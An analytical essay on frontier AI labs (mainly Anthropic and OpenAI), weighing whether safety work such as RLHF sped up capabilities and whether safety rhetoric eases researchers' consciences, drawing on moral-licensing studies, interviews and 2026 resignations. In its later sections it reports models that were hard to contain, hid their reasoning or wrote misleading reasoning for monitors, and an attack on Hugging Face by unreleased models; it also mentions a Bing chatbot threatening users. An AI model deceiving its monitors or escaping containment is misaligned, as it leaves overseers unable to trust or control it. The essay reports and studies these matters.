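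It is unclear how much RLHF mattered to sales. People much preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, but imitation training alone would have produced some of that improvement. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened users. Habryka, relying on another reader's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took the threats as a sign that imitation wasn't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

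Habryka also recalled safety researchers defending their work on RLHF by saying that nobody else was likely to do it. If so, they could hardly argue later that companies would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that doing it early let safety researchers move on to the next problem sooner. But he conceded that the next methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The head start therefore helped safety researchers less than he had hoped.

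### Differential progress

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Applied to AI, the argument assumes that dangerous AI will arrive eventually, so what matters is whether the means of controlling it are ready by then. A project that speeds up both capabilities and safety can still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety more.

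Suppose that for every month the field has a new training method early, the method saves safety researchers $s$ days of work and brings dangerous AI $c$ days closer. Without it, safety researchers would have had something equally useful to them after $t_s$ months, and companies something equally useful to them after $t_c$ months. The method therefore changes the time available to prepare by $s\,t_s - c\,t_c$ days.

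| Situation | $s$ | $t_s$ | $c$ | $t_c$ | Change in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method mainly helps safety | 2 | 12 | 1 | 12 | +12 |
| It mainly helps products | 1 | 12 | 2 | 12 | −12 |
| It mainly helps products, but companies would soon have found a cruder substitute | 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | +6 |
| It mainly helps safety, but safety researchers would soon have had another method | 2 | 4 | 1 | 12 | −4 |

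A lab can excuse its work by saying that others would have done the same thing anyway only if companies would have got their benefit much sooner than safety researchers got theirs, as in the third row. If someone else would have invented the method in the second row after 6 months instead of 12, the loss only shrinks from 12 days to 6. Christiano's case for RLHF is roughly that companies would have benefited sooner, since he expected product teams to get by with imitation and other quick fixes. His point about catching up would also help, because if half the lost time were recovered later, the net loss in the second row would be zero.

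The calculation assumes that a day of safety research is worth the same whenever it happens. Christiano himself expects most of the useful work to come when models are close to being dangerous, which makes early gains worth less. Nobody knows the values of $s$ and $c$, and a lab that estimates them for its own project has an incentive to be optimistic.

### Which safety research the labs published

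If commercial usefulness shapes safety research, it should affect which topics companies study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
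| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building small examples of misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category includes RLHF, and Delaney and colleagues write that the biggest benefit of such techniques is a more helpful product. Three papers addressed power-seeking, and Delaney and colleagues point out that some ways of curbing it could make models much less valuable. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred profitable safety research.

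Interpretability fits the pattern less well. It came second, although its commercial benefits are indirect and few customers would notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than ordinary business incentives do. The human feedback category also includes methods such as debate, which were far from ready for use in products.

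A count of papers is also a rough guide to effort, because one paper may take a month and another two years. It may also miss research on robustness that companies keep secret so that attackers can't learn from it. The balance has shifted since 2024. The review found no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but by August 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its own models during training.

### How a careful lab becomes another competitor

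Christiano thinks the stronger argument against safety-minded researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all, not that they worked on RLHF. Many of them did so at labs founded partly out of fear of AI. According to Delaney and colleagues, reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a May 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to a lab that had itself begun with worries about safety.

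Six years later, seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, which describes itself as an "AI safety and research company", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* says they wanted to build a rival focused on safety and on selling to businesses. Anthropic has since become OpenAI's closest competitor.

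The argument for such a lab holds only if someone will build powerful AI anyway and careful people have more influence in a frontier lab than they would outside it. The lab must also stay careful while it competes, and its arrival must not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

The assumption that AI was coming anyway is fairly plausible. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2022 Google had a capable chatbot. But it hadn't released the chatbot to the general public, and it hurried to do so after ChatGPT appeared. The technology would have come without OpenAI, but probably not as fast. Anthropic's effect is harder to isolate, because its founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI if they had stayed. Their departure made the field a good deal more competitive but added little talent to it.

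Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic's decision is good evidence of its motives at the time, and also shows how little a lab can achieve by holding back alone.

The assumption that a careful lab will stay careful has turned out to be the weakest. OpenAI dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project. Anthropic cited competition as one reason for weakening its promise to pause, and some of that competition came from OpenAI, which was also founded to make AI safer.

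There are also gains. Anthropic's rivals followed it in publishing safety frameworks, and Anthropic produced much of the interpretability research in the 2024 review. Whether these gains outweigh the extra speed depends on how much safer the frameworks made people, which is hard to tell because most of them commit the labs to so little.

### How a safety reputation pays for capability work

People can also speed up AI by joining or investing in a lab. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract the best staff and the most customers, and Burbano's experiments with online workers are consistent with this. A lab can use those people and that revenue for any kind of work, including capability work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including product manager and IT support engineer, among those it had "handpicked" to help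 with the world's most pressing problems.

The effect of a lab's reputation for being careful depends on what its recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 people join a lab because it seems careful, 60 to do capability work and 40 to do safety work. If 55 of the 60 would have done capability work at a rival and 10 of the 40 would have done safety work elsewhere, the lab's reputation has added 5 people to capability work and 30 to safety work. But if 30 of the 60 would have stayed out of AI altogether and 30 of the 40 would have found other safety jobs, it has added 30 people to capability work and only 10 to safety work. Labs could ask new employees about their other offers and publish the totals. Outsiders would learn more from these than from any mission statement. People can also change jobs after they join, as some Anthropic employees did recently when they transferred to safety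 work.

Anthropic's funding is harder to credit to its reputation for safety. The company raised $65 billion in spring 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to City AM. But its annualized revenue was on course to reach $50 billion in June, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*. Investors would have wanted a share of a company growing that fast whatever its views on extinction risk. Its reputation may still have helped indirectly, since about 80% of its revenue comes from business products, and businesses care about reliability.

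In June 2026, days after Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing, its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training models takes enormous amounts of capital and that public markets suit such a business. The same day, the company published a call for the world to be ready to slow down.

### What Anthropic told investors about AI that builds AI

The June call came in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point, but that AI was already speeding up its work. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

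The Miami Herald quoted Anthropic as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Anthropic meant a coordinated slowdown that would include itself. According to 杨, the paper compared this to a nuclear arms treaty but warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who kept going while others paused might take the lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies called for a slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share listings within the same fortnight.

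Anthropic's October prospectus described this kind of research as a business plan. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of that plan, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic warned in the first of its amendments that AI might improve its models faster than the company could develop safeguards for them, and admitted that it had been slow to notice large speed-ups in its own research. It said it did not intend to let Claude design and train frontier models entirely by itself, without effective human oversight, even if that became possible.

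Anthropic also said it might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Eight days later, in the second amendment, it said it had reached that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published an assessment that found, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the assessment covered only that model.

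AP (2026) reported on 5 November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) identifies the group as METR and attributes the doubling to Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. That is probably a large part of it, but Anthropic has also bought far more computing power and hired many more people, which would have sped up its work anyway.

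Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of having "two faces", warning in public while racing in private and boasting about it to investors. The claim that it races in private is weak, because Anthropic described its plans in a public prospectus, next to warnings about the same research. Anthropic can also consistently warn about the race while taking part in it if it expects its rivals to continue regardless.

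But in September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all". A company that has told shareholders its business depends on that research will find it hard to decide against doing it. Anthropic's legal purpose as a public benefit corporation won't require it to consider that option either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which includes building the technology.

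Other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. OpenAI sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement in spring 2026, and three start-ups working on it or on related tools have raised $650 million, $300 million and $50 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Their combined $1 billion is less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in its spring round alone, so they could hardly replace it. OpenAI and Google could, though perhaps after some delay. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop at once and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

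### Why acceleration doesn't prove a cover

The speed of AI progress is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. RLHF would have ended up in ChatGPT whether Christiano cared about safety or used it as an excuse to build a better product. The timing of his work makes the excuse seem unlikely. He started writing about the method in 2015, when most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical, and he left OpenAI to work on theory at the start of 2021, before the method had made anyone rich.

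Sincere people may speed up capability work more than cynics do. A safety reputation attracts idealistic researchers only if they believe in it, and they are more likely to believe founders who believe it themselves. The institute criticizes Anthropic by quoting the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But since Anthropic employs him to lead its alignment work and lets him say this before a share sale, it doesn't seem to be pretending to worry.

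It would be more suspicious if a manager repeatedly cancelled safety projects that had no commercial use and kept the label "safety" for those that did. The topics in the 2024 review are consistent with this, but we would also expect them if researchers were working on problems where they could make progress.

How much blame the founders deserve depends more on what they could foresee. In 2017 it would have been hard to predict that teaching a simulated robot to do backflips would help start a race between Google and Microsoft. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its research might advance faster than its safeguards, so it can't call the acceleration an accident. The institute calls this "reckless", which is a more plausible accusation than concealment. It would be a fair accusation if, without Anthropic, its rivals would have taken much longer to reach the same point.

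## How safety language could ease a researcher's conscience

The critics also claim that safety rhetoric lets researchers feel less responsible for what they build. Psychologists have described several ways this could happen, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people to let themselves behave worse after doing or affirming something good. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller popularized the idea in 2001. In one of their experiments, people who had just been given an easy chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. Having already rejected sexism, they seemed to worry less about appearing sexist.

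An engineer at an AI lab might spend the morning helping to write a post about the company's safety tests. That afternoon, a monitoring tool slows down a training run, and the engineer switches it off for the night, which would have seemed wrong the day before. Helping with the post made the engineer feel like a responsible person who had earned some leeway, though it did nothing to make the shortcut safer.

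If licensing works this way, staff who have done or affirmed something good would then behave worse than similar staff who haven't. The effect would also spread to unrelated behaviour, such as padding an expenses claim, because the credit isn't tied to any purpose. If people behave the same or better after a safety event, licensing isn't happening there. For the theory to apply to safety rhetoric, employees would also have to take personal credit for company promises that most of them didn't write.

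### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for ways of thinking that let people do harm without blaming themselves. *AI virtues* (2020), a paper on the ethics of AI work, summarises the main techniques. People justify the harm as a means to a higher end, describe it in mild language, compare it with something worse, deny personal responsibility, or avoid finding out about the consequences.

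Justifying a task by its high purpose is the closest to what critics suspect. A researcher feels uneasy about making a model better at hacking, then remembers the argument that the company has to be at the frontier to make it safe, and the task now looks like a duty. If this happens, staff should accept a risky task more readily after a reminder of the mission, even if they learn nothing new about the risk. Unlike a moral licence, though, the mission excuses only what it seems to require, so it shouldn't make staff less honest about unrelated things such as their expenses.

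Mild labels might ease a researcher's conscience. For example, an internal report might use "out-of-scope behaviour" to describe an agent breaking into another company's computers. If the label has this effect, staff who read that phrase should be less troubled, and less inclined to stop the project, than staff who read that the agent broke in. If both groups react alike, the phrase is only the kind of jargon engineers use routinely.

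Researchers could ease their conscience by comparing their lab with any rival that is more careless. When a team wants to skip a test, for example, someone might point out that a competitor would have skipped three. If researchers reassure themselves this way, we would expect them to tolerate more risk after reading about a reckless lab and less after reading about a careful one.

This is hard to apply fairly because a justification can be correct. Surgeons cut people open for a good purpose, and nobody thinks they are morally disengaged. If a careful lab does lower the total risk, an engineer who feels fine about working there isn't making a mistake. A double standard would look suspicious, though. An engineer might want ten experiments before believing that a new training method works. If the same engineer decided after one conversation that their employer makes the world safer, and kept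 believing it whatever the company did, comfort would explain the belief better than evidence would.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. It also applies to frontier models, because one team gathers the data, others train and test the model, and executives decide when to release it. If someone uses the model to do serious damage, every team can truthfully say that it didn't cause the damage alone.

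Safety rhetoric could further weaken the sense of responsibility of employees outside the safety team. If a company often praises that team, a pretraining engineer may conclude that preventing catastrophe is the team's job. We would then expect engineers to feel less responsible after the company expands the team, and the people furthest from the release decision to feel least responsible. The hypothesis fails if pretraining staff feel as responsible as executives.

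Each person's responsibility can be large even when many people share it. Suppose 1,000 employees build a model that has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or 0.1 per employee, which is an awful result for a year's work. An equal split also understates the responsibility of a team whose contribution was essential, since the model would not exist without it.

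### How strong is the evidence for licensing?

Psychologists have tested moral licensing many times, mostly in small studies. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 of these studies, with 7,397 participants. It estimated an average Cohen's $d$ of 0.31, which means the licensed and control groups' averages differed by 0.31 of the standard deviation within the groups. With an effect of that size, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect.

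The average study had 81 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.31 only slightly more than a quarter of the time. When studies are this small and journals prefer positive results, published effects tend to be too large, and Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for publication bias in two ways. One method measures how the effect changes as studies become more precise, and extrapolates to a perfectly precise study. It gave a $d$ of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other estimates how much more often significant results get published, and adjusts for the missing nonsignificant ones. It gave a $d$ of 0.18, at which a licensed person would behave worse than an unlicensed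 one about 55% of the time. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high, so the average effect is probably somewhere between zero and small.

Replications have been mixed. According to Donnelly's presentation *Moral Licensing* (2024), Many Labs 3, in which a large group of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, reproduced Monin and Miller's result but with a smaller effect. In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported that people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity and cooperated less. Three later attempts to reproduce those findings, with Dutch students and American online workers, failed.

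*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 people, found stronger licensing when other people were watching. This complicates the claim that safety language could ease a researcher's conscience. If licensing depends on observers, it is partly about what people think they can get away with in front of others, and much less about how they feel when alone. A lab's good reputation might then lead outsiders to forgive its shortcuts without easing its engineers' consciences.

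Donnelly also mentions evidence that good deeds requiring no sacrifice tend to be followed by licensing, while those requiring sacrifice tend to be followed by more good behaviour, though she stresses that nobody understands this well. If the pattern holds in labs, employees who only listen to a chief executive talk about safety, which requires no sacrifice, are most at risk of licensing, and those who gave up money or a promotion for safety are least at risk.

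### A charitable employer and its workers' shirking

In the most relevant experiment on employees, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for online transcription work (*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, 2021). It was a natural field experiment, so the workers thought it was an ordinary job. The employer told some of them that it gave money to charity. The number who cheated the firm by shirking their main duties was 24% higher when it used this message.

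That is a relative increase, so if 25 of every 100 workers would have shirked without the message, 31 would have shirked with it. An earlier version of the paper reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers, so the figure seems to depend somewhat on which workers the analysis includes.

Because the employer chose at random who heard about the charity, the message probably caused the shirking. Licensing is a less certain explanation for it. List and Momeni say only that the pattern fits a model of licensing. Workers might also have decided that a generous employer would be lenient, or that a firm with money to give away wouldn't miss a small amount.

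The workers in the experiment seem to have taken moral licence from their employer's good deed rather than their own, which is the extra step the theory needs. But a lab differs from a short online job in nearly every way, and the workers' misconduct harmed the firm. Applied directly to a lab, the result would mean that safety talk makes engineers slack off, which would slow capability work. Nobody has shown that the effect extends to risks employees impose on the public, as the critics' argument requires.

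For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and advertised its jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted people who were more productive and did better work. So a company's good image can help it hire better workers even if it makes some of them behave worse once they are there.

### What people who build AI say about responsibility

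Interviews give a much closer view of AI work than these experiments do, though they can't show cause and effect. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open source projects. Nearly all of them accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job.

One engineer who worked on general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer had used one to make gun barrels. Another, who built machine translation demos, thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. A technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye" to some of the social side.

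This is good evidence that people feel less responsible when many others share the work, but Widder and Nafus attribute this effect largely to the way engineers build software out of self-contained parts. Someone responsible for one part learns not to think about the others. The engineers talked about the limits of their responsibility as if they were simply facts about the job, and didn't seem to be making excuses.

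Talk of safety or ethics played a smaller role, and some of the engineers were cynical about it. One asked whether executives used "ethical AI" as a buzzword, and others saw it as a way to win customers. People who see such language as marketing are unlikely to draw much moral comfort from it.

The same people could also take responsibility in other settings. One found it hard to answer when friends asked whether his AI work was helping drones kill people. Another watched videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that her team's software might report them for resting. The team quietly gave the project a low priority until the client went away.

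Other interviews show a similar mixture. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis found that 21 practitioners in Australia spread responsibility among lawmakers, employers, users and themselves. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a developer called Divya first said that responsibility didn't necessarily lie with any specific group, but then argued that only developers who knew the data could remove its biases. Another developer, Manish, insisted that his peers couldn't blame the data. In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie say they believe companies encourage developers not to think about their responsibilities, and argue that this is morally unjustifiable.

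Frontier labs differ from most of these workplaces because they train their models and sell them directly, so their engineers have fewer strangers to pass responsibility to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at frontier companies. Twenty of the 25, and therefore at least six of the 11, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those six or more weren't avoiding information about the consequences of their field. But 182 people were invited, and those who agreed to an hour of questions about such risks may have been unusually concerned.

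In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), the journalist discusses her off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs. Many told her they expected mass job losses, and some thought their technology might kill everyone. One reason they gave for continuing was that cures for all diseases and great abundance would justify the harm along the way.

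This is a clear case of justification by a high purpose, but the purpose is abundance and has little to do with safety. A lab that never mentioned catastrophe could offer the same comfort. Critics who think safety rhetoric eases consciences need to show that it adds something beyond the older, simpler belief that technology makes people better off.

### Could talk of danger make staff feel more responsible?

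Someone who constantly hears that a technology could kill millions may find it harder to treat the work as just a job. Most people like to act consistently, and Kuper and Bott point out that moral licensing therefore conflicts with several prominent theories. One is self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they value partly by observing what they do. On this theory, an engineer who has publicly argued for caution would be more careful the next day, not less.

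Hypocrisy is also uncomfortable. In a field experiment published in 1992, Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues asked some swimmers to sign a poster urging others to save water and reminded them of their own wasteful habits. These swimmers then took shorter showers than a control group. A lab's staff are in a similar position if the company tells the public that AI is dangerous and a manager then wants to skip a test to meet a launch date. A junior engineer too shy to object on personal grounds can object by quoting the chief executive.

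If this hypothesis is right, staff who hear more about danger should report more problems, refuse more tasks and accept delays more willingly. The hypothesis would be wrong if they became gloomier but worked exactly as before.

Some evidence from outside the labs suggests that attention to ethics can trouble a person's conscience instead of easing it. Rattay and colleagues (2025) found that an ethics toolkit made difficult moral situations more visible to practitioners, who then had to cope with anxiety and frustration. Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Elevating Developers' Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development*, found that well-chosen arguments can make AI developers more aware of their own accountability. But those arguments told developers directly that they were accountable, whereas people speaking about superintelligence usually say "we" or "humanity".

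*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) looked at practitioners who considered responsible AI irrelevant to their work. In a test with 29 practitioners, concrete and surprising stories of harm got people to spend more time looking for possible harms than ordinary stories did. Staff may barely respond to a warning they have heard many times, and at a frontier lab the warning about extinction could easily become that familiar.

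Over a longer period, concern has risen across the industry. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), 26 people took part in both rounds and perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. That review of 161 studies of practitioners found the same trend, but also found that awareness often failed to change priorities at work. People lacked time, staff and support from their managers. Many grew frustrated, and some chose other work that their companies funded better.

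Such departures can mislead an observer. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 engineers are deeply uneasy and 20 of those leave. The share of uneasy engineers falls from 40% to 25%, though nobody's conscience has become easier. Recruitment can raise that share if a lab's warnings attract people who are already worried. People can also respond differently to the same safety talk. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger stayed, although he says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

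### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured how a lab's safety rhetoric affects its own staff. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, only two of which ran controlled experiments. Most of the 161 concerned older kinds of AI, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places still to be studied. Both the critics' claim and its opposite are therefore extrapolations from evidence about people in other jobs.

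A good test would give randomly chosen technical staff different texts to read before they made the same decisions:

| Text | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company's good deeds | "We delayed a model to improve its security." | Licensing |
| The mission | "We have to be at the frontier to make it safe." | Justification by a high purpose |
| A worse rival | "Another lab released its model after two days of tests." | Comparison |
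| A danger | "This model could help someone make a bioweapon." | Greater responsibility |
| Neutral news | "We have opened a new office." | Nothing (the control group) |

Everyone would then get the same facts about an imaginary training run with a faulty monitoring system, decide whether to start the run, and say how responsible they would feel for an accident. An unrelated temptation, such as a chance to overstate the time they had spent on the survey, would help to separate moral licensing from the belief that the mission excuses a particular risk. The researchers running the study should publish their plan in advance, and the employer should never see individual answers.

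To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, the higher of the two corrected estimates for licensing, the study would need about 485 people in each group, or more than 2,400 in all. Either several labs would probably have to take part, or the study would have to use fewer texts.

People might act differently at work than they do when deciding about an imaginary run, so a lab could also test the effect of a real safety talk. It could randomly assign half its teams to hear its next internal talk on catastrophic risk in March and the other half to hear it in April. Researchers could then count how often each half switched off a safeguard or reported a concern between the two talks. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to do this, if the companies agreed.

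## What lab researchers say about their own responsibility

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry.

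Coxon also tried to explain why his colleagues carried on. In a passage quoted by The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought that people at Anthropic had internalized them, but that they believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but he now doubted that any company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

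*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the researcher's appeal to other lab researchers, asking whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

### A colleague agrees and stays

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

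Coxon had claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone and that their companies are behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger and Marks clearly confirmed the first claim. Hubinger didn't endorse the second, and his statement that Anthropic is trying its best comes close to denying it. Still, Coxon and Hubinger disagree less than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but, as Stanciuc points out, he never called it fake.

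Hubinger's reply doesn't say much about why he stays. Stanciuc reads it as coming from someone who finds the usual reasoning about careless rivals a good enough reason to keep working. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation, and he calls them a threat in the title of his essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threat" is the wrong word for a warning from someone who is trying to prevent the harm. But a person who tells the public that his industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing them owes them a stronger justification for working in it than "trying its best".

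### How the companies responded

The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Anthropic told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Then on 13 September, the day after publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed. This let Anthropic treat Coxon, who had just called it irresponsible, as almost an ally. The two men still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted to keep improving them more slowly.

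paddo argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The second part now looks too strong, since Anthropic admitted outside evaluators in October and delayed a training run in November. Nobody outside the company can tell how much Coxon had to do with either.

Senator Bernie Sanders cited the episode while promising a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. He had evidently planned the publicity, as anyone leaving with a message might, but that doesn't affect whether the message was true.

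### Staff who doubt their models are fit to release

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

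Some of the staff thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

"Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and unnamed sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the report is consistent with what Hubinger and Marks had already said under their own names. It is harder to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior employees worry most. Perhaps Marks meant senior researchers and Mills's sources meant chief executives, or they were describing different companies.

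An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models supports this. If a model can do serious damage during testing, the people who train it can't leave all the moral responsibility to whoever later approves its release.

### What a resignation can show

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Either is a short time, though he had spent much longer at OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".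 His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes, and he can report what colleagues say in private, but he didn't expose any particular shortcut.

His sincerity is hard to doubt. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and Anthropic went public around that time. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he was also accusing of recklessness.

Researchers who leave a lab lose their unvested shares, which discourages them from quitting. Once the shares vest, leaving is easier because they may never need another salary, but criticising the company afterwards is harder because it could lower the share price. Someone with $5 million in shares loses $50,000 if the price falls by 1%. Anthropic seems to worry about financial motives. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates about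 putting the mission ahead of the future share price, and Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons.

The best-known earlier departures were those of Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who criticised them over risks, to let staff contact the board and regulators anonymously, and to protect staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it mostly covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

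California's SB 53 has since added some protection for staff who report catastrophic dangers. But it covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not help a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

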